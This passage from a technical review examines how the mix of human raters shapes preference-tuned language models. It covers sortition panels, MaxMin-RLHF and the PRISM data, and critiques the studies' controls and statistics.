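$$p = \eta\, p_A + (1-\eta)\, p_B,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares within each group. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B prefer the answer. Doubling A's share of the pool from 20% to 40% raises overall support only from 52% to 54%, whereas replacing B with A would change it by ten points.

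A small change in the mix of raters can still matter if the pool is almost evenly split. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B prefer an answer, raising A's share of the pool from 20% to 30% raises overall support for that answer from 48% to 52%, and strong tuning can enlarge that four-point change to nearly 40 points.

*No Preference Left Behind* provides evidence that real training exaggerates majorities in this way. On one poll question, models tuned in the usual ways leaned toward a view held by 56% of the group, while the output of a model tuned with the paper's method also included a view held by 8%. Across the poll data, the distance between the group's opinions and those of the small model Pythia-2.8B was about 0.34 after DPO, 0.12 after supervised tuning and 0.08 with the new method.

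### A panel chosen by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a model improves when its raters better represent the US public. They used sortition, a method from citizens' assemblies that fills a panel by lottery, with quotas to keep its make-up close to the population's.

The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of US adults, so a group that makes up 20% of adults would fill 18% to 22% of the places. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have enough women and enough graduates but too few women with degrees.

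Groups with few members in the pool limit the size of the panel. If the pool contained only 27 members of that 20% group, a panel could have at most 150 people, because 27 is 18% of 150. The largest panel that Sana and colleagues could form from PRISM's participants had 145 members.

Many panels can satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns a probability to each panel so that the person least likely to be chosen has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. People with the same quota traits get the same chance. The average chance was 145 in 1,394, or about 10%, but members of scarce groups had a higher chance.

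Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the panel model, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' preference pairs. For the weighted model, they kept every rater's pairs and weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s pairs, $S$ the panel, $k$ its size, $n$ the number of raters in the pool and $\pi_i$ rater $i$'s chance of selection. The two losses are

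$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(\theta \mid S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i(\theta).$$

The weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all possible draws. Rater $i$ contributes $L_i/k$ when on the panel and nothing otherwise, so the rater's average contribution is $\pi_i L_i/k$. These contributions sum to the weighted loss. For example, suppose a panel has two places. Ana always gets one because only she can fill a certain quota, and Ben and Carla each have a 0.5 chance of getting the other. If their losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the two possible panels have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.55. The weighted loss is (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2, which is also 0.55.

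This equality holds for any fixed model, but the two training methods can still produce different models, because a model trained on one panel also learns the particular tastes of its 145 members. If the benefit comes from representativeness, the weighted model should get it with less of that noise.

For comparison, Sana and colleagues trained one model on all the pairs without weighting them and another on PRISM's own US-representative subset. They started from versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had not been trained for chat. They tuned every model for 3,538 updates, which meant repeating the smaller datasets many times.

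To evaluate the models, they used a constitution of 75 clauses from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different order each time. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A model's score is how many of the other four answers GPT-5.2 ranked below that model's answer, on average.

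| Training data | Pairs | Raters | Passes through the data | Score, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5,737 | 145 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 9,541 | 230 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and beat the US-representative model 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%). The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback moves a model toward the values of a representative public.

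### Whether representativeness explains the panel's lead

Models trained for more passes through the data scored higher. The panel model had the most passes and the highest scores, the US-representative model was second in both, and the two models trained for two passes came next. The starting models had never been trained to chat, so the extra passes may have taught them to give better answers, whoever the raters were.

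The size of the panel's lead also makes representativeness an unlikely explanation. The next table shows differences in score for each size of model.

| Comparison | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, unweighted, over no training | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| All raters, weighted, over unweighted | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| US-representative subset over all raters, unweighted | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
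| Panel over all raters, unweighted | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

For the smallest model, replacing the full pool with the panel appears to help about eight times as much as training on the full pool does in the first place. For the raters' demographics to explain this gain, they would have to matter far more than everything else the model learned from 57,750 preferences.

Sana and colleagues recognized that the smaller datasets might simply have changed the models more. They measured the distance between each model's parameters before and after training, as a share of the parameters' size. The distance was 0.240% for the unweighted model, 0.235% for the weighted one, 0.275% for the panel model and 0.291% for the US-representative one. They then retrained the panel and US-representative models with fewer updates (2,200 and 2,100) to match the distances of the other two. The order of the models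 didn't change, and the panel model's lead over the unweighted model shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50.

This check rules out distance from the starting point as the explanation, but not repeated training on the same data. The shortened runs still made about 12 passes through the panel's data and seven through the US-representative data, compared with two for the full pool. Two models can also move equally far and behave very differently.

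A better control would be a model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, with the same number of pairs and passes. It would show how well training on a small dataset repeated many times works without quotas. Sana and colleagues mention random baselines when they explain how to estimate selection probabilities, but they report no results for one.

They also drew only one panel. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, two panels of this size would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance on a question that divides people evenly, and training could enlarge that difference. The intervals around the win rates don't account for this because they reflect only variation among the test questions. Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat the US-representative subset partly because LEXIMIN gives similar people equal chances of selection, which reduces the influence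 of unusual individuals. But those chances apply before the draw, and the quirks of all 145 people selected still go into the training data.

The panel resembled US adults in age, religion and the other quota traits, but only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM's US study. Another 27 were in the UK and most of the rest were elsewhere, so most members probably lived outside the US. Such a panel is unlikely to represent American values better than 230 people recruited to match the US population. More likely, the test measured qualities that people in many countries want from a chatbot, or the panel's lead came from the training.

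The comparison between the weighted and unweighted models is much better controlled. Both used the same pairs and the same number of updates, and their parameters moved almost equally far. The weighted model also depends less on a few individuals than the panel model does. Since nobody's chance of selection can exceed 1, the weighted data are equivalent to data from at least as many equally weighted raters as the panel, and probably many more. The weighted model's lead over the unweighted model was only about a seventh of the panel model's, but the two leads should have been similar if representativeness explained the panel's success.

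Even that small lead may not come from demographics. The weights also gave each rater's pairs the same total influence before adjusting for the chance of selection, while in the unweighted model, raters who supplied more pairs had more influence. Training a third model with equal weight for every rater would separate the two changes. Giving a rater more weight also gives more weight to the prompts that rater wrote, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of raters' judgments from the effect of their prompts.

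The margin of error may be too small as well. It is calculated as if the 3,000 test questions were independent, but there are 40 on each clause. If the results for two questions on the same clause had a correlation of just 0.03, the interval around 52.0% would include 50%. Sana and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the lead could be partly due to the random seed, although this is less likely because the lead appeared in all three sizes of model.

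Length is unlikely to explain this result. The longer answer won 53.7% of all comparisons, so if length were the only cause, the weighted model would have to give the longer answer to more than three quarters of the questions. The five rankings for each question also agreed well, but this only means that GPT-5.2 was consistent, and Americans might judge the answers differently.

### Simulated groups in changing proportions

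The sortition study compares different pools but doesn't vary one group's share step by step. Researchers have mostly done that with simulated raters. An early example, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier simulated the 80% of users who preferred positive reviews, and a rule that picked the shorter review simulated the other 20%. The tuned model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

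The majority in this experiment cared little about length. If the majority split evenly between long and short reviews while the minority always picked the short one, short reviews would have 60% support overall. A minority's preference can therefore go unmet even when nobody opposes it, because the model gains more reward from satisfying the majority.

For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the users, with a different set of preferences for each group. They varied the ratio between two groups, trained a single reward model on the mixture and used it to tune the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's. The accuracy figures in the table are for one pair of groups, and the win rates are averages over three pairs.

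| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate over original model, majority | Win rate over original model, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had occurred by the time the other group was twice as large. On answers that divide the groups, a two-to-one majority is enough to decide the ranking, and a bigger majority mainly makes the reward model more confident. The loss would be hard to notice in overall accuracy, because weighting the groups by size gives 68.6% at a ratio of 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1.

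At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, on average chose the original model's answers over the tuned model's, so tuning had left the minority worse off. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, but the minority's win rate was lower at 10:1 than at 1:1 for all three pairs of groups.

Real groups would probably show a weaker effect. Everyone in a simulated group follows the same instructions, so on a disputed pair nearly all of one group may oppose nearly all of the other. If two real groups split 60–40 and 40–60, a pool with twice as many raters from one group would give that group's favorite only 53% support. The simulation also had only 30 training users per group, so at a ratio of 10:1 the minority could have had at most three.

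Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the smaller a group's share of the pool and the more distinctive its preferences, the worse a single reward model must fit it. For two groups, this follows from the mixing formula. The pool's split differs from group A's by $1-\eta$ times the gap between the groups, so it moves away from A's preferences as A's share falls. What they call an impossibility result rules out only a perfect fit for groups that disagree.

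Their solution, MaxMin-RLHF, trains several reward models. An algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best explains the user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. The language model then learns to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The method by Ramesh and colleagues has a similar aim but doesn't use reward models. Sortition, by contrast, gives groups influence in proportion to their share of the population.

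With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average win rate was 57.2% and the majority's was 56.6%. Its model appears to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in both groups, so the fair comparison is with the ordinary model trained at a 1:1 ratio, where the minority's win rate was 52.9%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF with little minority data. They repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20% and found that the minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect the worst-off group, but it can't help much if that group's reward model is inaccurate.

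The 20% figure is not a general minimum. According to the theory that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the error in a separate reward model depends on how much data the group supplies, not on its share of the dataset. A 5% minority in a dataset of a million pairs could supply enough data, while a 20% minority in a small dataset might not.

Their alternative learns features from everyone's data and weights them separately for each group. On film reviews, it raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69 when the minority supplied 1% of the data, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, it scored 0.29 against 0.14 when the minority's share was 5%, but MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better at 15% and 20%. The setup favors shared features because the researchers made both groups prefer short reviews in one task and correct answers in the other.

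Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, changed the mix of raters for a classifier of offensive language. They started with 3,000 real tweets, each with 12 real ratings, and created two equally common types of rater, lenient and strict. Lenient raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters were more likely by the same amount. They compared a balanced pool with pools that had two or three lenient raters for every strict one, averaging over five seeds each.

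When lenient raters outnumber strict ones three to one, and the two types' rates of "offensive" labels are 30 points below and above the average, the pool's rate is about 15 points too low. The classifiers' probabilities became less accurate as the types grew further apart. But the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions were about equally good for every pool, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the problem.

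Eckman and colleagues corrected the two-to-one pool by copying each strict rater's labels once, which brought the probabilities back to about those of the balanced pool. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction didn't help on the full set of tweets but helped somewhat on the most disputed ones. Copying labels restores a group's share but adds no information about its views. The simulated raters differ only in strictness, so the result applies to safety filters but not to reward models that compare answers.

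### Real raters choosing among existing models

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's real ratings to study who benefits when different people choose a model. They write that the ideal experiment would train models on different samples of people and measure how well each model served everyone else. As a substitute, they let each sample pick its favorite from the 21 existing models, then measured how the wider population had rated that model.

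One experiment drew samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from PRISM's US-representative group, as well as samples of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population rated lower. Samples from a single demographic group tended to pick models that suited people outside that group less well. For example, samples of men gave worse results for everyone else than mixed samples of the same size.

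Models picked by samples of White people scored better with the US group as a whole than models picked by mixed samples, but worse with people who weren't White. The average over a whole population can therefore improve while a minority does worse, as in the simulations with GPT-4. The results were similar in the UK, and when Kirk and colleagues measured how often people chose a model instead of how highly they rated it.

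The simulation may exaggerate the harm to people outside the sample. Kirk and colleagues didn't use separate people to evaluate the chosen model, so women in a mixed sample helped choose the model and then judge it, whereas women had no say in a choice made by men. Some of the mixed sample's advantage could come from this overlap. Evaluating the model only with people who had no part in choosing it would remove the problem.

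Kirk and colleagues also point out that the groups may have chosen differently because they had different conversations. Choosing a different sample of raters can only keep a finished model or replace it with another, whereas changing the training data can alter a model slightly. The size of these effects is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer's model would change with a new mix of raters.

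If people disagree as much as the US participants did, even a perfectly representative pool would produce a model that many of them like less than some alternative. The most popular model was the US participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the four or so they saw.
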